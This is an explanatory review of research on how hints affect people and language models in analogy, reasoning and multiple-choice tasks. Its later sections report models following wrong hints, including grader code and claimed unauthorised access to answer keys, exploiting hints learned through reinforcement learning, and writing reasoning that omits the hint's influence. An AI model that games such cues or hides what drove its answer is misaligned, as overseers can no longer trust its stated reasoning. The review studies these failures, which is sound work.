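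Both sides have direct evidence about GPT-4, and their findings are compatible. Finding the next letter only requires looking at the printed list, while measuring the distance between two letters requires counting. Difficulty with counting is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's trouble with Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, which mostly involve neighbouring letters. It is a better explanation for problems where the letters are two apart.

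Counting letters also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave people and models grids of digits with one entry missing. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's did not fall. GPT-4 could locate the gap in a simple grid in all nine tries. Some other task demand may be responsible, because when the gap is at the end, the answer is the next thing to write, which is what a language model learns to predict. But the case for a robust underlying ability gets weaker if each failure has to be explained by a different obstacle.

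Besides counting, the code could turn the strange letters into something like 5 6 7 8 changing to 5 6 7 9, which is a familiar kind of problem. Lewis and Mitchell designed the altered alphabets to remove that familiarity. Webb and colleagues answer that restating a strange problem in familiar terms is part of how people reason by analogy, and that GPT-4 did the restating itself. This is a fair reply, because nobody told the model to translate the letters or told it which features of the strings were important.

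In one type of problem, the solver has to extend a sequence with the letter two places after the last one. The version of GPT-4 that could run code got nine of ten such problems wrong because it assumed that the distance was one without checking the example. It got the tenth right after using code to check. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that difficulty with counting limits GPT-4. But noticing that the distance might matter is arguably part of seeing the analogy, and the code tool did not help with that.

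GPT-4 with code also failed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. In 16 of them, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example, so the scoring may understate its ability. For example, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. People also make many errors of this kind.

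The results therefore show that GPT-4 with a code tool could solve many of these analogies, but not that a way to count was all GPT-4 lacked without the tool. A more direct test would print each letter's position beside it, for both people and models, and leave the rest of the problem unchanged.

Some newer models have no trouble with the altered alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on the same kinds of problem, with 600 problems at each distance.

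| Model | Letters one apart | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the earlier human score of 51.5% on the two-apart problems. An altered alphabet clearly doesn't stop models in general from solving these problems, but this result can't settle what limited GPT-4. Long and colleagues do not say whether the models could run code, and the problems had been public for years. How much reasoning a model does also affects its score. At low effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-apart problems. Some models still had difficulty repairing a sequence, and Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of those problems when the letters were two apart.

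### Bias against models and bias in their favour

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use both disputes to argue that researchers often judge models unfairly by human standards. Psychologists accept that people can fail a test despite having the ability and can pass without it. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study models almost always apply only the second point, so they readily explain a model's success as a trick but treat its failure as a lack of ability.

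Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. They describe three other possible causes. The test may impose irrelevant demands, as in Hu and Frank's experiments. The model may have too little room to compute before answering. Or one process inside the model may interfere with another. For example, small networks that learn a form of arithmetic can contain a general method but still make errors because memorised answers interfere with it.

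They also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a successful method because people would use a different one. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add, provided that the method works on new numbers. By this standard, GPT-4's use of code to solve letter puzzles is acceptable if it generalises, even though people don't solve them by programming. The code version did almost as well on a second scrambled alphabet.

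Comparisons can also favor the model if researchers keep adjusting a prompt until it succeeds. Part of the gain is luck. Suppose a model solves half of 100 problems on average with each of three prompts. If chance affects each score independently, the highest of the three will average about 54%. A researcher who rewrites a prompt after studying the model's mistakes may also put part of the solution into it. People in experiments usually get one set of instructions, and researchers don't report only the results from the wording on which they did best.

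Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts and used the one that worked best for the models, which still fell well behind people on the simple problems. Because this tuning favoured the models, it strengthens the finding, but it would be a serious weakness in a study that found models ahead.

A deeper difficulty is that a determined defender of a model can always propose another obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf accept that success can mislead as well as failure, and they want researchers to test proposed obstacles, ideally by examining the mechanisms inside the model. An obstacle should lower the score and be separate from the ability in question. Experiments can establish whether it lowers the score, but whether it is separate depends on how one defines the ability, which is why the argument over counting continued after both sides had their data.

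### Same words, same information or same ease

"Equal help" could mean that people and models read the same words. This is simple to check and leaves researchers little room to favour either side. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, came close to this standard with new puzzles that pair words with symbols. For example, if "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, the solver must work out what goes with "oval". Questions came in sets of four, and the answers to earlier questions stayed visible. The best models matched people in several conditions, but models were more sensitive to the order of the lines and did worse when an irrelevant line, such as one pairing "pillow" with A P, was included.

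The same instructions can help people more than models, or models more than people. Lewis and Mitchell rejected a prompt that closely followed their instructions to people, including a worked example, and the models did better with a much shorter one. People's lead would have been larger if the researchers had insisted on the same wording for both. Misleading wording can also affect the two groups differently. Webson and colleagues found that people tend to follow deliberately misleading instructions more faithfully than models do.

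Equal help could instead mean the same information, in whatever form suits each solver. Lampinen's prompts moved towards this, but they contained less information than the students had received. Matching the students would have required dozens of examples with feedback. Both versions of Chinchilla did better with eight examples than with two, so their lead over people would probably have grown. Experimenters also can't equalise what the two sides already know. The students already knew what it means to take a test, and a model may have read thousands of similar puzzles.

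A third meaning of equal help is that people and models should find the task equally easy to understand. This comes closest to what researchers need to compare abilities, and it may require different wording and unequal amounts of information. Two examples might be enough for a model where a person needs 40 practice sentences, or the other way round. Researchers can check understanding separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did by asking for the next letter. But this approach also gives researchers the most freedom to tune the help each side gets.

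The line between understanding a task and doing it is also unclear. A person can look back at a printed alphabet and step along it letter by letter, but GPT-4 needed code to do this reliably. A fair comparison should allow the code if this stepping is only part of understanding the question, but if it is part of solving the analogy, the code gives GPT-4 help that people did not get.

What counts as equal help depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm that wants to know whether its staff or a model will do better with an existing set of written instructions should give both the same words. A psychologist who wants to know whether a model can make analogies at all should try to make the task equally easy for people and the model to understand, and also report the scores without the extra help.

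## Why can a hint change a model's results more than a person's?

On the factory problem, telling solvers that they could use one of the stories raised GPT-4's solving rate by 93 points and the business students' by two. Both groups read the same stories and hint, so unequal help doesn't obviously explain the gap. There are at least six possible explanations. Several could be true at once, and some explain poorly the cases in which people gained more than models.

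### The story is still in front of the model

Each time a language model produces a token, it can draw directly on its context, which is all the text in the conversation so far. A story from the start of the conversation is therefore still available word for word. A student who read the story several minutes ago has to remember it, and probably remembers a simplified version. A pointer hint may therefore demand less of a model, which only has to give more weight to text it already has.

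In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) compared how models use information in context with how they use the same information learned in training. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, but it tends to fail when asked who taught Aristotle. It can easily answer the second question if the sentence is in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues argue that models use specific facts from training only when the current task cues them. When they added a retrieval system that put the relevant training text back into the context, performance improved on many of the tests that models had failed. Their system was guaranteed to find the right text, unlike a person trying to remember.

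A small cue may then be enough. Fan and colleagues gave a model the opening episodes of another model's reasoning. Of the problems it could solve only with this help, 90% took no more than the first 25 episodes. They describe these early episodes as setting a direction, but the episodes also contained real working, so they were much more than pointers.

Access to the text explains why a short pointer could be enough, but not why GPT-4 needed one. The model had both stories in its context without the hint too, and still failed almost every time. It is also unclear whether people do much worse when they can't reread the text. Of the students who got Gick and Holyoak's pointer hint after memorising the fortress story, 92% solved the radiation problem. In an earlier experiment, where students could look back at the story, 76% did. The 92% comes from only 12 students, so the comparison is rough,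 but it gives no sign that memory was the obstacle.

Models can also fail to use what is in their context. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as they completed analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies whose separate facts the model knew. When a model answered correctly, they could often decode the relation, such as "author of", from its internal states. When it failed, the relation was more often missing. They tried to repair the failures by swapping in a first pair from an analogy the model had solved, which changed its behaviour in at most 38.4% of cases. Copying internal states from one part of the sentence to another corrected up to 38.1% of the rest. Even at these best rates, about 38% of the failures remained after both repairs.

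Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say find a relation fairly easy to apply once someone has cued it. That overstates how easily people do this, because half of the students who got Novick and Holyoak's number hint still didn't fully transfer the garden method. But if models often find a relation and then fail to apply it, a pointer hint should help them little in those cases, however close the story is.

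An experimenter could test the access explanation by varying both the hint and whether the solver can see the story while working. People could work with the story still on the screen, while a model could be trained on the story and then given the problem without the story in the conversation. If access matters, the hint should change people's results more when they can still see the story, and change the model's results less when it has to work without it.

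### Acting on whatever the prompt mentions

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. A model trained this way may learn to use everything in a prompt, and so treat a hint as an order. Many students ignored the hint, while GPT-4 reported using both stories in nearly every run that included it.

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* attributes the models' overuse of the stories to a demand effect and cites *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023). That citation gives the idea little support. Gui and Toubia measured consumer demand, in experiments where a model plays a shopper. They mention demand effects only as a reason for not telling human participants what a study is about.

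One of their results does bear on hints, though. When the prompt also gave the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers often pay little attention to competing prices. Mentioning the competitor's price seems to have made it the only factor in the simulated shoppers' decisions.

Better evidence comes from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), which gave eight models a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is in them. In some rounds, the game suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed its largest entry. People took the suggested basket 37% of the time, and the models took it 62% to 99% of the time.

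Following the suggestion seems to have lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o earned about 171 points a round without a suggestion, the same as people. With an early suggestion, people earned 172, but no model earned more than 159. This is close to what the explanation predicts, since the models acted on a cue that was no better than chance.

Other parts of the experiment fit this pattern less well. When the game labelled one basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, up from 51%. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini rose to about 100%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed near the human rate. The default was also usually a sensible choice, and the models earned about as much with it as people did. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched 34% of the time and o3-mini only 15%. So the same model can follow one cue more often than people do and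 another less often. Cherep and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, but did not test for it.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, came closer to testing for demand effects by telling models which psychology experiment they were in. In the Asch experiment, several people working for the experimenter all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose scripted five such answers before asking the model. None of the three models conformed when Bose described this as a group task, but gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83% of trials when Bose named the Asch experiment. In some replies, it gave the correct length and then said it would follow the group.

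That looks very much like a model producing the result that the prompt suggests the experimenter wants. But the two Llama models hardly changed. People tend to persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but even gpt-oss-120B never showed this effect, whether or not the prompt named it. Bose also points out that the words "Asch conformity" may simply work as an instruction to conform. Naming the wrong experiment would help settle this, but Bose has not yet tried it.

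A hint's effect also depends on what the model already knows. In anchoring experiments, people's estimates drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the number and 1 means repeating it, people score about 0.5. gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on ordinary facts, which suggests that models don't act on every cue. It scored between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, where repeating the number is reasonable because the model has no other information.

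Compliance also explains GPT-4's claims about the stories better than it explains its solutions, because an instruction to use a story doesn't contain the answer to the factory problem. But the instruction can make a model try each story in turn, and the scoring did not penalise poor ideas drawn from the wrong story.

Giving the same hints to a model before and after instruction training would test whether that training makes it more likely to obey them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which reports nine business experiments on 11 models, identifies instruction training as a key reason why models reproduce human results. Agrawal and colleagues' mathematics hints helped commercial chatbots but not base models, which also suggests that the training matters. However, the chatbots and base models were different models, and a base model may also be worse at using a good hint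 for reasons unrelated to obedience.

### Working out what kind of answer the question wants

The factory problem is vaguely worded, and a solver can't tell from it which particular answer the scorers wanted. From a hint to use a story, the solver can infer that the answer should resemble something in the stories, which rules out most of the alternatives. The model may have been able to produce the intended answer without the hint but had no reason to prefer it.

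People share this uncertainty but may have less of it. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that models lack the background assumptions people bring to a test. Someone who has just summarised two stories for a researcher can guess that the stories matter. If people do guess this, they learn less from the hint.

Gui and Toubia call a way of prompting ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. Any model that answers one correctly must then get the other wrong, so a better model won't help. Their prompt gave a product's price and asked whether the shopper would buy. It could mean "what if a researcher sets the price at $8?" or "what if the price happens to be $8?" The answers can differ because a high price in a real shop usually means that competing products cost more too.

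GPT-4o-mini's responses evidently reflected the second meaning. For 40 grocery products, they implied that competing prices and past prices had risen along with the price in the prompt. As prices rose from zero to twice the normal level, the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell, while purchases by about 1,000 real people only fell. Adding an explanation to the prompt that the price was random narrowed the average gap between the model's purchase rates and the real ones from 53 points to 40. Every model tested improved, by between 1% and more than 60%.

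The explanation of the experiment may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, whereas the old one asked it to act as the customer. Imitating shoppers is also quite different from solving a puzzle. A study that Lin describes is closer to problem solving. In it, GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked whether a character in a story knew something, but it answered correctly when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know.

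If uncertainty about the task is important, hints should help most on open-ended problems and least on those where anyone can recognise a correct answer. This broadly fits the evidence so far. GPT-4's large gain came on the open-ended factory problem, whereas single hints on Han and colleagues' brainteasers added only a few points, though the hints and models also differed.

An experimenter could test this by showing solvers an unrelated puzzle with the kind of answer scorers accept, without mentioning the stories. If GPT-4 then split the factory's supplies among several routes, the hint would have worked mainly by describing the task. Such help has to stay vague, since Lin warns that a prompt that specifies the task too fully measures only whether the model follows instructions.

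### Recognising a famous problem

GPT-4's training data almost certainly included the radiation problem and descriptions of the experiments built on it. A prompt containing a story about beams of radiation, a puzzle and a hint to use the story resembles those descriptions. The hint may have completed the resemblance, so that GPT-4 recalled what solvers are supposed to do and hardly needed the story.

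Researchers can test for recall by keeping a task's structure and replacing its content. Bose did this with the Asch experiment, replacing the lines with strings of made-up symbols. When the prompt named the experiment, this change reduced gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 83% to 39%. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt also told it to be cooperative and value group harmony, and its rate fell from 46% to 4% with the symbols. This drop would be expected if Llama was reproducing the Asch experiment from its training data. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 97% to 86%, so most of it did not depend on the familiar materials. The Llama models were worse than gpt-oss-120B at matching the symbols, which makes the results harder to compare.

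In another case, the effect was larger with new content. People tend to prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. When the prompt named the experiment, this change in wording shifted gpt-oss-120B's choices by 62 points for the textbook story about a disease outbreak and by 79 points for an invented story. A model that was repeating the textbook figure would have shown a larger shift for the textbook story. The model may still have learned how such experiments usually turn out and applied that to the new story. Bose also used only one story of each kind.

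The same could be true of GPT-4. The factory problem was new, so GPT-4 could not have memorised its answer, but it could have known that such puzzles are solved by splitting something up and bringing it back together. One test would be to give the hint without the stories. If "this is like the radiation problem" works as well without the full story as with it, the solution is coming from training. New stories with an unfamiliar kind of solution would test the opposite case, because the model could only use what was in its context.

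### Six minutes and little reason to try

Some of the gap may come from how the students did the task rather than from how models work. The students had only six minutes and may have skimmed the instructions, which a model processes in full.

The experiment did little to exclude people who weren't trying. According to *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, the attention check removed students who finished the whole survey in under three minutes, although the survey allowed three minutes for each story. A student who rushed through in five minutes would have stayed in the sample. The researchers also removed two students who had pasted in answers from a language model.

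Of the 12 students who said they had used the radiation story on the factory problem after the hint, at most four (33%) got the solution from it. If every student had taken the hint and done as well as those 12, at most about 33% would have solved the problem, and the hint effect would have been at most about 27 points instead of two. With only 12 students, the true rate could be as high as 61%, still well short of GPT-4's 100%.

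Inattention could therefore explain a good part of the students' poor result, but probably not all of it. The calculation assumes that the students who ignored the hint were no better at the problem than those who followed it. It also leaves out time. More time might have helped the 12 too, as it helped people with Bowden's trick riddles.

Researchers could easily test this explanation by paying students for correct answers, lifting the time limit and asking each student to restate the hint before starting. They should also ask both people and models for one best answer, which would remove the advantage of writing quickly.

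### One model many times and many people once

Fifteen students differ in what they know, how carefully they read and how they approach a puzzle, while 15 runs of GPT-4 use the same model with the same training and differ only through chance in the choice of each token. Lin notes that such runs may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people are.

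A simple model illustrates why this could matter. Suppose that each attempt has a margin, a number that says how far the solver is above or below what the problem requires, and that the attempt succeeds if the margin is above zero. The margins follow a normal distribution with average *m* and spread (standard deviation) *s*, and the hint adds 2 units to every margin. Then

rate without the hint = Φ(*m*/*s*)

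rate with the hint = Φ((*m* + 2)/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For a group to start at 5%, *m* has to be −1.645 × *s*. The first two rows of this table start there. In the last two, the groups have the same average margin instead.

| Spread | Average margin without the hint | Rate without the hint | Rate with the hint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
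| 0.5 | −0.8 | 5% | 99% | 94 |
| 4 | −6.6 | 5% | 13% | 8 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 0% | 2% | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | 23% | 40% | 17 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such margins. In the first two rows, the hint helps every attempt by the same amount, yet the first group gains 94 points and the second gains eight. The gap remains when measured in odds of success, which rise about 2,000-fold in the first group and less than threefold in the second. The first group gains more because its attempts are so similar that they cluster just below the threshold, and the hint moves nearly all of them over it.

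The last two rows matter as much as the resemblance to the factory problem. In those rows, the uniform group is too far below the threshold for the hint to lift it over, and the varied group gains more. Low variation therefore predicts that a model's result on any single problem will tend to be all or nothing, not that models gain more from hints in general.

In other experiments, models do vary less than people. Bose tried to reproduce a study in which people state a preference and guess how many others share it. Repeated runs of one model agreed so closely that nearly all or nearly none of them stated a given preference, but the model's guesses stayed near modest majorities. This reversed the usual human error, and Bose discarded the result as a product of the method. Lin describes a related failure, in which models did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds because their errors were too similar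 to cancel out.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, measured how effect sizes change when responses vary little. They ran 14 psychology studies on four models, with 1,000 responses for each setting, and varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were larger than 4 standard deviations, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human studies exceeded 2. Most effects shrank as the temperature rose. This is partly because dividing even a small difference by a tiny standard deviation gives a huge number. A hint effect measured in percentage points avoids that problem but can still jump, as in the first row of the table.

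*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) also found that some models reproduced the direction of effects seen in people, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of those effects. It doesn't show that low variation caused these differences.

Researchers would need many problems, rather than many runs, to test this explanation. If it is right, a model's hint effects on individual problems should cluster near zero and near 100, and the average over a large and varied set should be much less extreme. It would also help to vary the wording, because a single prompt shows only a small part of how a model can behave. Lin describes a case in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

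### Cases in which people gained more

Several of these explanations don't fully account for the results of the five non-reasoning models in the journal version of the business experiment. All five, including GPT-4, had the stories in their context and got the same information about the task from the hint, yet most gained little from it on the factory problem. Access, compliance and a clearer task may all have helped GPT-4, but even together they are not enough for a hint to help. A model also has to apply the idea to the new problem, and Lee and colleagues found many failures at that step.

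The experiment on inventing product features also fits poorly with the first two explanations, easy access and a habit of compliance. The models had a source of inspiration in the prompt and explicit instructions to use it, but people still benefited more. The models may have had less room to improve.

Gick and Holyoak's students are the strongest case of people gaining a lot from a hint, which raised their solving rate by 72 points even though they were working from memory. Human limits therefore depend heavily on preparation. The example with margins suggests one reason. Because the students had just memorised the same story, nearly all of them may have been a single step from the answer. Catrambone and Holyoak's results would fit this explanation, since students who read two relevant stories gained far more from the hint than those who read only one. This is speculation, but researchers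 could check it by measuring how well each person can explain the story before giving the hint.

Uncertainty about the wanted answer and the students' lack of time and attention look like the most promising explanations for the factory result. The first fits GPT-4's success with a problem that has many reasonable answers, and the second fits the large number of students who used neither story. Low variation probably made the gap look more extreme than it would over a larger set of problems. Compliance remains a good explanation for why GPT-4 claimed stories that didn't fit. Recall is hard to rule out for any puzzle built on the radiation problem, but it can't explain why GPT-4 almost always failed without the hint unless the hint triggered the recall. Nobody appears to have run experiments on both people and models that would separate these explanations.

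## What happens when a hint is misleading or irrelevant?

A solver that copies whatever answer it is given will do very well as long as the answers are right. An experimenter therefore has to include some wrong hints as a control to find out whether it is copying. If the solver follows right and wrong hints equally often, its success with the right ones shows compliance and is only weak evidence of understanding. Xia and colleagues used wrong first letters as this kind of control, and models did worse with them than with a plain retry.

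### Correct examples that lead people astray

Help can be correct and still mislead people. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jars. One problem was to get 100 units with jars holding 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that all worked this way, people had to measure 18 units with jars holding 15, 39 and 3. The old method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but adding 15 and 3 is much quicker. Most people who had done the earlier problems used the long method, while nearly everyone in a control group used the short one. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) reports that later experimenters replicated the finding.

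Luchins also included a problem that the old method could not solve. In one experiment, 58% of schoolchildren failed it under ordinary conditions, and 97% failed when they believed they were taking a speed test that would affect their grades. When Luchins warned some people "Don't be blind", most switched to the short method, although the warning contained nothing about jars.

Gick and Holyoak found a similar narrowing with the radiation problem. Students given no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions besides the one with several weak rays, compared with 1.17 for students given the fortress story. Ideas such as shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive came from 28% of the first group and 2% of the second. The experimenters asked for every idea, even rejected ones, so the students probably weren't just leaving out ideas they thought were worse.

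These averages leave out the solution that the story suggested. With it included, the totals are about 2.2 proposals without the story and 1.9 with it, so the story mostly replaced other ideas with the one it suggested. That helps if the story fits the problem, but would hurt if it didn't.

Their third experiment, in which students first had to solve the general's problem themselves, shows how a poor source can do harm. Twenty-four students suggested sending small groups of soldiers one after another down a single road. Ten of them (42%) then suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with three of the other 21 (14%). This doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students may not have believed it would work, since they were writing down every idea they had. They had also come up with their own solutions to the general's problem,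 so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Psychologists have produced the same kind of fixation by showing people wrong answers as clue words before or during a puzzle. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) reviews this work and notes that the effect is stronger when the wrong answers come to mind more easily.

### Instructions for the wrong task

In 2022 Webson and Pavlick gave language models useful, misleading and irrelevant instructions for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They assumed, without testing any people, that anyone who understood the instructions would do much better with the useful ones. The models did about equally well with all three kinds, so Webson and Pavlick doubted that models use instructions the way people do.

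In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) collected 597 responses from online workers and gave the same items to four models. Some instructions described the task correctly, some described a different task, and others were irrelevant remarks, such as a complaint about English grammar. Some items had no instruction.

In one misleading item, a passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe. The next sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The instruction asks whether the passage and the sentence have many similar words. Someone who follows the instruction should answer yes, and someone who ignores it and judges whether the sentence follows from the passage should answer no. The two tasks had opposite answers in every misleading item, so a single reply indicated which task the person or model was doing.

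People usually followed misleading instructions. When given irrelevant remarks instead, they mostly worked out the intended task and did it well, contrary to the earlier assumption. On the item with the complaint about grammar, people scored 79% and the models scored between 67% and 83%. A model that succeeds despite an irrelevant instruction is therefore behaving much as people do.

People and models did respond differently to the misleading instructions. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge whether the sentence followed, regardless of the instruction. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. If a model does the usual task even when asked for something else, its good score with the proper instruction is no evidence that it used the instruction.

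### Wrong and unrelated hints in mathematics

Agrawal and colleagues also made two bad versions of the mathematics hints that raised models' average score by less than three points in 2024. They introduced deliberate errors into some and replaced others with hints for a different problem.

| Models | No hint | True hint | Hint with errors | Unrelated hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 53.6% | 56.2% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
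| Closed commercial models | 66.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.3% |
| Base models | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |

Bad hints lowered scores by about seven points on average, more than twice what true hints added. The commercial models were much more robust. They scored 2.4 points higher with an unrelated hint than with none, which may be chance or a small effect of having any hint at all. If it is such an effect, only about half of their five-point gain from true hints came from the hints' content.

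Base models, by contrast, scored three points lower with a true hint than with no hint, but 22 points higher with a true hint than with an unrelated one. They evidently distinguished relevant from irrelevant text, even though any added text seems to have distracted them.

Models trained to reason can also lose accuracy when a problem contains irrelevant material. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to mathematics problems, which lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without such training, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Details about people or things related to the problem's subject lowered scores the most. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems and found that a small reasoning model gave the extra words much more weight when it answered wrongly. The words may have misled the model, but a model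 that was already going wrong might also return to them more often.

### Suggesting a wrong answer

The most direct test of compliance is to put a suggested answer in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes one version that added a suggestion and another that rearranged the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). The models gave plausible explanations for their answers but left out the influence of these cues.

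In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. There were six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from the user or a Stanford professor
- an earlier reply, written by the experimenters, in which the model had already chosen the option
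- a black square beside the right option in ten examples, and beside the hinted option in the real question
- a hidden label on the question that included an answer
- a piece of computer code that appeared to be the grader's answer check
- a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

The models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to other options. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer. In a further experiment, models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

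Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models with blunter versions of the six hints. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. The table gives results for five of the hints, with switching rates calculated from Young's counts.

| Hint | Runs in which the model switched to the wrong answer | Switches that the reasoning attributed to the hint |
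|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 54% | 79% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47% | 78% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 54% |
| Answer key in the question's label | 26% | 70% |
| The model gave this answer before | 11% | 36% |

The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it in 3% of runs, a rough estimate of how often a model changes its answer by chance. If the rate was the same for the "gave this answer before" hint, more than a quarter of the switches under that hint were not caused by it. Excluding them would raise the 36% to about 50%.

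### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Estimates of how often models acknowledge a hint depend heavily on who judges the reasoning and how. Young reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75% of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found, and *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than the originals, and the main judge was a model that had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. A second method, which mostly searched for key phrases, found that models acknowledged the professor hint 97% of the time, compared with 54% for the main judge.

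A person who reads only the final answer, and not the reasoning, will often miss a hint's influence. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a hint had changed the model's answer in 10,506 cases. In 55% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 12% it mentioned the hint in neither.

Anthropic had written in its safety reports on several newer Claude models that they seldom used such hints any more, so the test no longer worked. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this in 2026 by repeating the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less than those in the 2025 study, although Fable 5 had the highest rate of the ten Claude models Redwood tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to a user's opinion, but it followed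 the black square on 24% of questions and the grader's code even more often.

All 30 models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 points. Some of this gap arose because a model can find the right answer on a second try without the hint. When Redwood excluded questions that a model sometimes got right unaided, the median gap fell to 19 points. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but Redwood could see only summaries of their reasoning.

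Cornish and Rogers found an even larger gap with 445 logic puzzles, nearly all of which DeepSeek-R1 solved unaided. They added a developer's note saying that the correct answer was (A). The model mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 puzzles where the note was wrong and in only two of the 146 where it was right. This is partly expected, since the model has nothing to explain when the note agrees with its own answer. But the correct notes did affect how the model worked. It rechecked its answer or considered alternatives in 45% of those 146 puzzles, compared with 62% without a note. With a wrong note, it did so almost every time.

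The wrong note changed the model's answer to (A) in 31 puzzles. In one of them, the model correctly deduced that the answer was (B), mentioned the conflict and answered (A) anyway. An examiner who saw only the answer might have concluded that the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

Models often use correct hints without mentioning them, so a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether a hint helped it, just as people's own reports were in Maier's two-string experiment.

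### Comparing gains with losses

A simple model shows what such a comparison should look like if a solver is only copying. Suppose that it solves a share *b* of problems unaided. When someone suggests an answer, it copies the suggestion on a randomly chosen share *c* of the problems and otherwise works as before. Then

rate with true hints = *b* + *c*(1 − *b*)

rate with false hints = *b* − *cb*

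Suppose a solver gets 20% of problems right without hints. If true hints repair half of its failures and false hints spoil half of its successes, true hints add 40 percentage points and false hints take away only 10. It is therefore better to compare the share of failures repaired with the share of successes spoiled than to compare changes in percentage points.

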